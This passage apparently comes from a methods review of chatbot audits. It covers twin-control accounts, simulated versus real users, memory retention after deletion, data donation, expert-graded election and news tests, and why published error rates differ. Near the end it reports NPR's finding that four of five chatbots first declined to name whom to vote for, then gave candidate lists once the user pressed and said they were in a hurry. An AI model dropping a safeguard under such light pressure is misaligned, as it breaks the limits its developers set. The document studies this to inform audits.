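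The next step is to give each account a history. Jarin and colleagues invented two people, each with about 83 personal details ranging from age to past illnesses. They used a language model to turn the details into about 13 conversations per person, most 10 to 14 turns long, in which the details came up during everyday tasks. They added typos and unfinished sentences to some messages. They chose rare but plausible details so that a chatbot that later produced the right one was unlikely to have guessed it. To isolate the effect of distrust in elections, auditors could give two accounts the same conversations about recipes and work emails and change only the few that mention voting.

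The auditors then open a new chat for each test question, because earlier questions can affect later answers. Hannák and colleagues searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters. Although they were searching from Boston, the second search returned the chain's stores in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited at least 11 minutes between searches. Waiting may not work for a chatbot with memory, which could store something from the first question and use it in the tenth answer. Auditors can reduce the problem by asking every account the same questions in the same order, so that all accounts carry over the same earlier questions. Using a new account for every question would work better but is rarely affordable.

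Auditors should send each question from all the accounts at the same moment and from the same area, unless they are studying the effect of location. Hannák and colleagues also sent all their searches to one fixed Google IP address, to avoid differences between data centers. Chatbot auditors have no equivalent way to ensure that every account reaches the same version of the model.

Finally, the auditors save the whole answer, with its links, the time, the model name on the screen and the contents of any memory page. If they record only a grade, nobody can later check whether two "accurate" answers differed in other ways, such as a warning about fraud that only the skeptic received. Gemini's replies appear on the screen gradually, so to copy them in full, Jarin and colleagues had their software reread each one until two readings matched.

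### Twin controls

Two identical accounts can receive different answers, and an auditor who ignores this will mistake chance for personalization. Hannák and colleagues therefore included a duplicate account in every experiment. To test the effect of gender, for example, they created two female accounts, one male account and one listed as "other". Each ran the same 120 searches every day for 30 days. The two female accounts had the same settings and did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results was noise.

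Let *D*(*A*, *B*) be the share of items that differ between the answers to accounts *A* and *B*. If *T* is the treated account, which has the trait under study, *C* is the control and *C*′ is the control's twin, then

effect of personalization = *D*(*T*, *C*) − *D*(*C*, *C*′)

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 100 questions that each call for five recommendations. Of the 500 items, 32% differ between the treated account and the control, and 20% differ between the twins. The auditor attributes the remaining 12 points to the profile. Without the twin, the auditor would have attributed the full 32% to personalization. The 95% confidence interval for the 12 points would run from about 7 to 17 if every item were independent, but the five items in a list usually depend on one another, so the real uncertainty is greater.

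The choice of *D* matters a good deal. In a pilot test, Hannák and colleagues compared the Google results received by two browsers with no history. The sets of results were almost identical, with an average overlap of 0.998 out of 1, but agreement on their order was lower, at 0.88. The choice would matter even more for a chatbot, because twins will almost never receive the same paragraph word for word. An auditor who compares exact wording therefore can't detect an effect, since nearly every pair of answers already differs. Comparing the deadline each answer gives, or the answer's grade, leaves much less noise.

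Subtracting the twins' difference can also hide a real effect. Imagine that a chatbot recommends one of two films to the control accounts at random, each half the time, but always recommends the first film to the treated account. The treated account and the control differ half the time, and so do the twins. The formula gives zero, although the profile plainly changed the chatbot's behavior. Adding a twin for the treated account, *T*′, solves this:

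effect = *D*(*T*, *C*) − ½ [*D*(*C*, *C*′) + *D*(*T*, *T*′)]

In the film example the treated twins never differ, so the effect is 50 − ½(50 + 0), or 25 points. For questions with a single answer, this version equals ½ Σ<sub>k</sub> (*p<sub>k</sub>* − *q<sub>k</sub>*)², where *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* are the probabilities that the treated and control accounts receive answer *k*. It is zero only when each answer has the same probability for both accounts.

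One pair of twin control accounts does not protect against A/B tests. If each account is equally likely to get either version, there is a one-in-four chance that both controls get one version and the treated account gets the other. The controls would then agree, and the difference between versions would look like an effect of the profile. The remedy is to use several accounts in each condition.

Hannák and colleagues used the same method to measure personalization among real people. Through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, they recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users at $2 each. Each participant's browser ran 80 searches through the researchers' server, which sent the same searches at the same time from two fresh accounts that served as controls. On Google, results differed between a participant and a control 11.7 percentage points more often than between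 the two controls. On Bing, the gap was 15.8 points.

When the researchers used made-up accounts to look for the cause of the personalization, only being logged in and the location of the IP address had a measurable effect. Stated age, stated gender, and search and browsing histories built to suggest a particular income or ethnicity made no difference. Among the real Google users, too, most of the personalization the researchers could identify by eye came from location. But all the participants' searches had reached Google from the same IP address, so Google must have known where they were from some other information, which the made-up accounts lacked. A finding that simulated users get no personalization therefore applies only to the histories the researchers gave them, and real accounts may contain something else that matters.

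### Comparing simulated users with 800 real ones

The field test by Wang, Ho and Koyejo allows a direct comparison for chatbots. The researchers recruited 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Nine of the 13 prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, haircuts and credit cards. Two were science questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, and two asked whether an everyday action was ethically acceptable.

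The API runs used the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Besides the plain prompts, they included three kinds of simulated user:

- A history user came with a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot.
- A relevant-history user came with the WildChat conversation closest in subject to the question.
- A profile user came with a short description, such as a mayor who wants to improve public health in the village, followed by five personal details, such as having eight grandchildren.

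They measured the variety of the recommendations in three ways, using 100 answers from each group. They counted the different items, calculated how often the five most popular ones appeared, and computed the entropy,

*H* = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of all recommendations that went to item *i*. If all 100 answers listed the same five companies, *H* would be 1.61. If no company appeared twice, it would be 6.21.

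Real users' answers varied more than the plain API answers on all nine questions and all three measures. Tesla, for example, appeared in 93% of the API answers but 35% of the real users' answers. Answers from the simulated history and relevant-history users varied less than those from real users, while answers from the profile users often varied more. The researchers consider profiles a promising way to simulate personalization if the distribution of answers can be made to match that of real users.

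That condition is hard to meet, and measures of variety can't show whether a simulation has met it. A simulation can have the right amount of variation and still give users the wrong answers. For example, the entropy would stay the same if every "Tesla" in the answers became "Toyota", or if the chatbot gave each user's recommendations to somebody else.

In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues used the same field test to show that simulated users can lead an auditor to report extreme stereotyping that hardly any real users encounter. Following a common method from earlier research, they added a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to prompts sent to GPT-4o mini through the API. The model recommended the film *Black Panther* to 100% of the simulated Black users and 6% of the White ones, and *Little Women* to all of the simulated women and none of the men.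 In the field test, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to only one of the 400 real users, 200 of whom were Black.

The contrast may be smaller for people who have told ChatGPT their race, since a statement in the prompt is a much stronger signal than a hint in an old conversation. But simulations can also show too little personalization. When the researchers asked for dating apps through the API without a profile, GPT-4o mini never suggested one aimed at queer users. In the field test, 14 of 77 queer ChatGPT users received such a suggestion. ChatGPT also recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants, only two of whom identified as queer men, a pattern few researchers would think to include in a simulation.

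Simulated profiles can affect scores as well as recommendations. Wang, Ho and Koyejo gave 514 MMLU questions to the API models with ten simulated users of each type they tested. Scores varied more across these users than across repeat runs without a profile. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without a profile. The top two models on a public leaderboard for the same questions were 0.6 points apart, so a different choice of simulated user could reverse their order. The researchers could not afford to have real people ask all 514 questions, so it is unknown whether real histories lower Gemini's score in the same way.

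The field test also lacked a twin control, so some of the extra variety among real users may be due to chance. Some may also be due to the change of access route, since the simulated users went through the API. A few hundred answers from blank accounts on the two websites would have shown how much the products' answers vary without any personal history.

### Chatbot memory as an audit problem

Auditors of older personalization systems could build a history out of clicks, but a chatbot with memory makes its own notes from what the user writes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without any detectable request from the user. According to a classification that relied on a language model, 52% contained psychological information such as goals, beliefs or fears. One recorded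 a user's fear of failure when making big career decisions.

An auditor can't easily write a chat history that leads to notes like these. Even in the conversations that produced at least one note, only about one message in eleven triggered a new one. The process is also hard to reproduce outside ChatGPT. Dash and colleagues used three openly available models to imitate its note-taking, and the results were about 60% similar in meaning to the real notes. A simulated user who announces "I am a 55-year-old conservative" gives the chatbot a much neater profile than most real people do.

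Different products can also retain different information from the same history. Jarin and colleagues gave each chatbot their invented people's conversations, then deleted the chat history but kept the memory. They looked for the personal details by checking the memory page, asking each chatbot what it remembered, and then asking about every detail separately. They then deleted the memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again.

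| Chatbot | Details found in memory by any method | Details shown on the memory page | Direct questions that revealed the detail, memory kept | Direct questions that revealed the detail, memory deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

These differences complicate comparisons between products. Suppose auditors give ChatGPT and Claude the same election-skeptic history and find that it changes ChatGPT's answers more. ChatGPT may respond more strongly to what it has stored about a user, or it may have stored more of the history. The finding would still describe what happens to a user with that history, but the companies couldn't learn from it what to fix.

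The memory page may show less than half of what the chatbot has kept, so auditors can't rely on it. Asking the chatbot is unreliable too. In the field test, 251 participants had given ChatGPT their name in its settings, but when they asked "What is my name?", ChatGPT told 39% of them that it didn't know. It also gave a name for 36 participants who had not supplied one, and 15 of those names were wrong. A detail that a chatbot fails to mention may therefore still influence its answers.

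Deletion did not reliably reset a used account. Copilot revealed almost as many details after deletion as before. In a second version of the test, which included phrases such as "remember this" in the conversations, Copilot's rate after deletion was only 1.9%, so even one product may not behave consistently. With just two invented people, the study was too small to show how often deletion fails in general. Still, auditors have good reason to open new accounts for each condition instead of clearing old ones.

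### Letting a language model play the user

Scripted users behave more rigidly than most people. A script might, for example, like every conservative post and ignore everything else. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had the language model GPT-4o make the decisions for 1,120 accounts on the social network X. The accounts ran for 24 days, beginning on the day of the 2024 US presidential election. The model received each post with a description of the person it was playing, and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

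The researchers wrote 14 such descriptions using census data and political surveys, and gave each one to 80 accounts. Twenty of these displayed the age, gender and location in the description. The other 60 formed three groups of 20, each with one of those visible traits changed. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same throughout, so an account that looked 25 to X and one that looked 55 followed the same rule of behavior. The quantity they estimated was

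Δ = E[*Y* | *s*<sub>1</sub>, *π*] − E[*Y* | *s*<sub>0</sub>, *π*]

where *Y* is an outcome such as the share of political posts in the feed, *π* is the rule of behavior, and *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> are the two versions of the visible trait. In most earlier audits the trait and the behavior changed together, so researchers could not tell which of them the platform was responding to.

Averaged over all 14 descriptions, the effects of age, gender and location were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But effects in opposite directions seem to have cancelled out in the averages. When Morosini and colleagues examined each description separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. They treat this part as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. Even so, an audit that used a single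 invented person could easily have reported a clear effect, or none, depending on who that person was.

This design works even if GPT-4o doesn't act exactly like a human. If it likes too many posts, it does so on both sides of the comparison, and a constant bias cancels out. The bias doesn't cancel out in estimates of how much political content a typical user sees, and the researchers had told GPT-4o to interact with at least one in every five posts. All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on a stated age when it has little other information about a user.

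That study did not test a chatbot, and its method would be harder to apply to one. On X, the simulated user reacts to posts that other people wrote. With a chatbot, the user's own words become the history, so a model playing a retired farmer may leave traces of its usual writing style that the chatbot responds to. Conversations from different accounts would also diverge, as they did when a language model played the deluded user in the comparison of ChatGPT's two access routes. A fixed script keeps every account's messages identical, but then the user ignores what the chatbot has just said. A live model responds naturally but adds random variation, so auditors would need more accounts to detect the same effect.

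### Field tests and data donation

The alternative is to work with real people's accounts. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) gives one reason to do so. It presents a tool that tailors research reports to the reader. The tool beat its competitors in tests with synthetic users and language-model judges, but interviews with real users then uncovered nine kinds of error that the judges had missed.

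A field test puts standard questions to chatbots through users' accounts, with their existing chat histories, but many participants may drop out. In the test by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 1,606 people started the survey and 800 finished it. Some were reluctant to create or log in to a chatbot account, and others lost patience with slow replies. The researchers had already limited the test to 13 prompts because people in a pilot study gave up when there were more. If those who dropped out had more private or unusual histories, results from the remaining 800 would understate personalization.

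Researchers also have to trust participants to follow the instructions. Wang, Ho and Koyejo examined 50 links that participants had submitted as proof of the chatbot's answers. Fifteen did not work and three led to a different question. Of the remaining 32, 27 showed the right question and answer, four included earlier conversation although participants were supposed to open a new chat, and one had the wrong content. These errors would have little effect on a broad comparison, but they could obscure a difference of a few points.

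In a data donation, people give researchers their past conversations. ChatGPT users can export their full history, and EU law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that companies hold about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected histories from 300 people, who were paid $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for a survey and other files. Donors had an average of 461 conversations each. The average was 1.8 in WildChat, the source of the borrowed histories in the 800-user study, and its users knew that researchers would share what they typed. The difference is partly because *Bowling with ChatGPT* accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over 90 days. Still, one WildChat conversation is a poor substitute for a regular user's history.

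Donated histories can reveal harms that an auditor would not think to simulate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A language model rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers, first on their own and then alongside a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. Without the summary, it flagged high-risk advice in about one in five conversations. With the summary, that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations first rated safe were rated unsafe for that user. Fitness advice, for example, looked harmless without information about the user's medical conditions.

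The rater was a model rather than a doctor, and a model that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may be more likely to rate advice as dangerous. The summaries also included everything the user had ever told ChatGPT, some of which the product may not have carried over from one conversation to the next. The increase therefore measures how badly the advice suited the person, and only part of it may reflect a failure to use available information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could not keep the question the same across donors or change one trait to see what happened, as they could have with simulated users. The answers they studied were also up to three years old.

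Few people are willing to donate their chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on 2,884 established ChatGPT users, of whom 767 completed an earlier study and donated their histories. Of those, 425 took part in the follow-up, or about 15% of the original group. People who donate also differ from those who refuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with fictional characters, were more likely to donate if they had used the service for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single, and less likely if they reported higher well-being. The researchers adjusted their results statistically for these differences. This kind of selection would especially affect an audit of personalization, because people who tell a chatbot more about themselves give it more to personalize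 with.

Protecting donors' identities can conflict with letting them withdraw their data. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between participants and their histories, so it could not delete a donation on request. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) allowed donors to withdraw. It removed names on the donor's device before the upload and ruled out ever publishing the conversations, since a combination of life events can identify someone even without a name. Both arrangements are reasonable, but when the conversations stay private, outsiders can't check how the researchers coded them. Donors also can't consent for everyone they mention. In the 800-user study, participants shared memory notes that included information about their friends and children.

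Researchers can avoid some of these problems by having volunteers build new histories. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people talked to a chatbot for two weeks through an interface built by the researchers. This method gives researchers a complete record of each history, so they can put the same question to the model with and without it. However, two weeks is short, the participants know that someone will read what they write, and the interface is not the commercial product.

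Researchers can also use real accounts to check simulated ones, and Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest that others use their field data for this. Researchers doing so have to look at which users received which answers. In the field test, both chatbots gave men and women clearly different haircut suggestions, but their film recommendations differed little between groups. Simulated users that reproduce both results would be more credible than ones that match only the overall variety of answers, at least for those models and questions.

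## Small audits graded by people

A script can show that two voters received different answers about mail ballots, but someone who knows the election rules has to decide whether either answer is right. In a small audit, people with that knowledge read the answers themselves, usually between a hundred and a few thousand.

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes the 2024 test that Meta called "meaningless." The questions went through the API, but more than 40 election officials and other experts rated 130 answers for accuracy, completeness, harm and bias. An answer counted as inaccurate if a majority of them rated it so.

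### What expert readers catch

Some errors in that test were obvious, such as Meta's Llama 2 telling the testers that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows. A program with a list of correct facts could have caught this, but it would probably have missed the problem with Claude's answer about fraud allegations in Georgia in 2020. That answer called them "a complex political issue" and left out the official reviews that had upheld Joe Biden's win. The phrase isn't plainly false, but the answer could lead a voter to think the result is still in doubt.

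Omissions are just as hard to detect automatically, because every name on an incomplete list may be correct and the grader has to know who is missing. In States United's 2026 round, ChatGPT's candidate lists were incomplete 88.9% of the time, according to CyberScoop, even though outright errors had fallen to zero.

A human grader can also consider where in an answer a correction appears. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked six chatbots about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One story was that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had received medical treatment in France and then stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published one. The answer did not mention until its sixth paragraph that no official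 confirmation could be found. NPR did not count such answers as successful debunkings, because they affirmed the false story in a misleading way, even though they also gave helpful information.

Graders need to check an answer's claims, not just whether it sounds plausible. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried factual errors, as reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

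Small audits are also quick. NPR and NewsGuard collected their answers in mid-July 2026, when some of the false stories were only weeks old. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asks chatbots about false claims while they are still circulating online. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of its trial. For example, most of the models it asked said an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, so a slower study would have missed those errors. The 39 errors show what kinds of mistakes chatbots make during breaking news, but not how often they make them.

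### NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt

NewsGuard also runs a recurring audit of whether the leading chatbots repeat false claims. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the audit's innocent, leading and "malign actor" prompts. In the monastery story from the NPR test, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026. An innocent user, for example, might ask whether Ukraine bombed the monastery. A user giving a leading prompt would ask why Ukraine bombed it, as if the claim were true. A malign actor might request a ready-to-publish news article saying that Ukraine attacked it.

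Critics say the leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard answers that real people, including propagandists who want false articles in bulk, use all three kinds of prompt. This is a good reason to test all three, but it doesn't determine how much each should count in an average.

In an invented example, a chatbot repeats a false claim in response to 5% of innocent prompts, 25% of leading prompts and 60% of malign ones. An audit with equal numbers of each would report a rate of 30%. If 95% of real users' prompts about such claims are innocent, 4% are leading and 1% are malign, the rate in actual use is about 6%, though both rates are correct for their own mix of prompts.

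The choice of prompts matters in the dispute over the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, and that this repetition has infected AI models. NewsGuard tested chatbots on claims from the network, and a 2025 study in the *Harvard Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated disinformation much less often than in NewsGuard's audit. Different prompts can produce such a gap even if the chatbots behave identically in both tests. NewsGuard's audit better shows whether a propagandist can get help from a chatbot, while a test with neutral questions is closer to an ordinary reader's experience.

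The choice of false claims can matter as much as the wording. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. An auditor who picks obscure claims that few journalists have debunked will therefore tend to find more errors than one who picks famous hoaxes. If the obscure claims come mainly from one propaganda network, it is also hard to tell whether the errors were caused by the network's volume or by a lack of better sources.

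NPR and NewsGuard used only neutral and leading questions in their joint test, two for each of 15 false stories, or 30 questions per chatbot and 180 answers in all. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that such queries are "rare" and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. Rarity is a reasonable objection to using the result as an error rate for all of Gemini's users, but it doesn't affect what the test measured, which is how chatbots respond when people do ask about a foreign propaganda story.

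The objection about useful context concerns the grading rules. NPR's graders checked whether an answer opened by correcting the claim, analyzed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer counted as a debunking only if it did all three. NPR called answers that did one or two "muddled" and counted them as failures. For the comparison with search engines, however, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the story at all. By that narrower standard, the chatbots failed less often than traditional search results. Citing the failure rate from one part of the study alongside the search comparison from another would therefore mix two definitions of failure.

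Refusals also complicate the definition of failure. NewsGuard's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Excluding refusals, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35%, an increase of 9 points instead of 17. If every response either repeated the claim, debunked it or declined to answer, the share that debunked it also rose, from 51% to 65%.

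NewsGuard usually reports only the average for all the chatbots it tests. It argues that all of them have repeated false claims, and that naming the worst performer would draw attention away from industry-wide flaws, though it says it may begin to publish individual scores. The case for doing so is strong, because people use particular chatbots, and an average of ten may describe any one of them poorly. In Forum AI's study of news answers, an average of about 30% contained at least one factual error, but the share ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok.

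### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a 2025 study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, sharing the work among 22 media organizations. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, with significant sourcing problems in 31% and significant accuracy problems in 20%.

Newsrooms are well placed to spot outdated answers about subjects they cover every day. One answer to DW's questions named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, and another named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general after Mark Rutte had taken over. Both men had held those posts for years, so the answers would look right to a reader who had missed the change.

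The graders also assessed whether an answer gave enough context and kept opinion apart from fact. An answer could be factually correct and still have a significant issue, such as crediting the wrong source. Some of the coverage missed this distinction. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds* treated the 45% as an error rate in its headline, but the study's closest figure to an error rate is the 20% for accuracy.

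DW's results were worse than average, with significant issues in 53% of answers and accuracy problems in 29%. Its questions may have been harder, or its journalists stricter. Separating these explanations would require two newsrooms to grade some of the same answers. For similar reasons, the overall 45% rate of significant issues doesn't show that chatbots had improved since February 2025, when a BBC-led study found problems in more than half of AI-generated news summaries. The later study involved many more newsrooms.

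The kind of question also mattered. Straightforward factual questions, such as where Elon Musk was born, were less likely to produce significant issues, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This may explain much of the contrast with *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which put 2,100 factual questions based on same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. The best systems answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when they were multiple-choice, but their accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to write the answers themselves.

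A chatbot could do well in the multiple-choice test by Suzgun and colleagues and poorly in the EBU's test without having changed. The multiple-choice test checks a single fact against a known correct option, so grading it takes no human judgment. The EBU's graders assessed an entire answer, including its sources and what it left out. The models in the 2026 study were also newer, so some of the difference in results may be real improvement.

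### Why the midterm figures disagree

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, news reports gave error rates from about 5% to 48% for roughly the same chatbots' answers about those elections. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, gave four different rates from one study. Her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), had commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to collect answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. By late October it had 151,872 answers, and it assessed a sample from that month for accuracy.

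Across all questions in the sample, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear factual error or a misleading claim. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A journalist could therefore cite the same announcement for an error rate of about one in twenty or one in seven.

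None of the four rates is the "real" error rate. An election official deciding whether to warn voters would care most about the 5.9%, because an outdated detail may do no harm. A company improving its product would want the 13.9%, because the next outdated detail might be a deadline, which could do harm. The 5.1% depends heavily on how many questions were about subjects other than voting rules, such as who was expected to win or the candidates' records.

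IFPG took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept their exact wording. Its questions therefore probably represent ordinary voters better than questions from experts would, although people may ask a chatbot longer or more personal questions than they type into a search box. The overall average of 13.9% is also a poor guide for someone who uses only one product, because the products differed widely. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

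Forum AI reported higher figures. *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written article in The Stochastic Parrot comparing how eight news outlets covered the subject, attributed to Forum AI an error rate of almost 40% for election queries. That figure was probably rounded up generously from the one in Bloomberg Government, which reported factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Forum AI's own account, *Introducing NewsBench*, gives about 30% for all 12,542 answers and about one in three for "voting-relevant topics".

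Those topics included Iran, the economy and AI as well as election procedures, so Forum AI's result is mostly about news that might influence a vote and much less about how to cast one. Forum AI also counted any verifiable error, including a wrong date or a stock price that was off by a few dollars. IFPG's 5.9% and Forum AI's one in three measure such different things that neither is evidence against the other.

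Any rate based on "at least one error" also rises with the length of the answer. If an answer contains *n* factual claims and each has an independent probability *e* of being wrong, the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the error rate per claim, *e*, is 2%, an answer with five claims has a 9.6% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance. A chatbot that writes long answers can therefore look three times as unreliable as a terse one, even if their claims are equally accurate. Auditors can avoid this by grading individual claims, but that takes longer. It also changes the meaning of the result, because one wrong deadline can mislead a voter even if the answer's other 19 claims are correct.

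The 48% comes from *The Washington Post* and is the share of chatbot voter guides that failed to name the congressional district, not an error rate. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county and analyzed more than 3,000 of the results. Of the guides that named a district, 22% named the wrong one, which is about 11% of all guides (0.52 × 0.22). Nevertheless, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) appeared under the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate."

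A missing district is still a serious gap in a voter guide, since every voter has a House race on the ballot. Counting both missing and wrong districts, 59% of the guides failed. A voter who gets no district may look it up, but one who gets the wrong district may prepare to vote for a candidate who isn't on their ballot. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave a wrong district least often only because they typically gave none. An audit that published only the share of wrong districts would give a perfect score to a chatbot that never named one.

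The *Post*'s sample also had about one guide per county, so a rural county in Wyoming counted as much as Los Angeles County, which has far more people and is split among several districts. Finding the right district is probably harder there, so the error rate for a typical voter could well be higher than 11%.

| Figure | Answers included | What counted against the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% (Gardner) | All voter questions in an October sample | A clear factual error |
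| 10.9% (Gardner) | All voter questions in an October sample | A clear error or a misleading claim |
| 13.9% (Gardner) | Questions about how to vote | An outdated or inaccurate fact |
| 5.9% (Gardner) | Questions about how to vote | An error that could mislead a voter |
| Nearly 36% (Bloomberg Government) | Forum AI's questions about elections | Any factual error |
| 48% (Schaul and Duncan) | All voter guides | No congressional district named |
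| 22% (Schaul and Duncan) | Guides that named a district | The wrong district |

OpenAI and Anthropic disputed some of the findings when McQue covered them for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of her story, reports that NPR also ran a small test. NPR posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When NPR asked again and added that the user was in a hurry, four of the five gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative.

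OpenAI said that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This objection appears to concern NPR's test and not IFPG's error rates, which came from common search queries. It would be a good objection to a claim about typical users, but NPR's test showed that a little persistence is enough to get around a refusal, and showing that doesn't require a typical user. Anthropic similarly reported, from its own data, that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. That figure suggests such requests are rare, but it doesn't measure how often Claude gets a registration deadline wrong.

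Anthropic's other objection, which did concern IFPG, was that part of the research had used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that its internal comparison had found Claude's API and web answers comparable. As with the 2024 dispute, whether the objection holds depends on how many questions were asked through both the API and the web, and how the grades differed. "Comparable" could mean a gap of one point or ten, and earlier comparisons have found gaps in both directions.

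The audits agree more on how the products rank than on how often they make errors. Forum AI found factual errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41% of Claude's, while IFPG found rates of one in ten and one in three on voting questions. In the *Post*'s test, Claude gave the wrong district for more than one address in five, and ChatGPT was among the products that did so least often. These studies used different questions and graders at different times of year, so the gap between the two products is unlikely to be an accident of one study's design. It could still reflect something other than reliability. If Claude wrote longer answers or was more willing to give a definite answer, that would have raised its error rate in all three studies.

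### How grading mistakes change an error rate

So far the grades themselves have been taken as correct, but graders overlook some errors and flag some good answers. Let *p* be the true error rate, *s* the share of real errors that graders catch and *f* the share of good answers that they wrongly flag. The rate they report will then be, on average,

*q* = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and the graders catch 90% of its errors but wrongly flag 5% of its correct answers. They will report an error rate of 9.25%, nearly double the true one. Of those 9.25 points, 4.5 come from real errors and 4.75 from correct answers. More than half of the answers listed as errors in the published appendix would therefore be correct, and the company could point out each one.

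The same graders would estimate a bad chatbot's error rate much more accurately. If it were wrong 40% of the time, they would report 39%, because the errors they missed would almost cancel out the good answers they wrongly flagged. Grading mistakes therefore distort low error rates the most. As chatbots improve, good answers make up more of the sample, so false alarms make up more of the reported errors.

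Measured differences between products also shrink. With these graders, a chatbot with a true error rate of 10% would have a published rate of 13.5%. It makes twice as many errors as the one at 5%, but its published rate would be only about one and a half times as high.

An auditor who knows *s* and *f* can reverse the calculation:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the figures above, this correction turns the reported 9.25% back into the true 5%. In practice the auditor has to estimate *f* from a set of answers whose correct grades are known, and small mistakes in that estimate change the result a lot. If *f* were really 3%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of 7.2%, and if it were 8%, the true rate would be only 1.5%. IFPG's 5.1% rate for clear factual errors is low enough for such mistakes to matter. Graders who caught 90% of errors and wrongly flagged 2% of good answers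 would report 5.1% when the true rate was about 3.5%.

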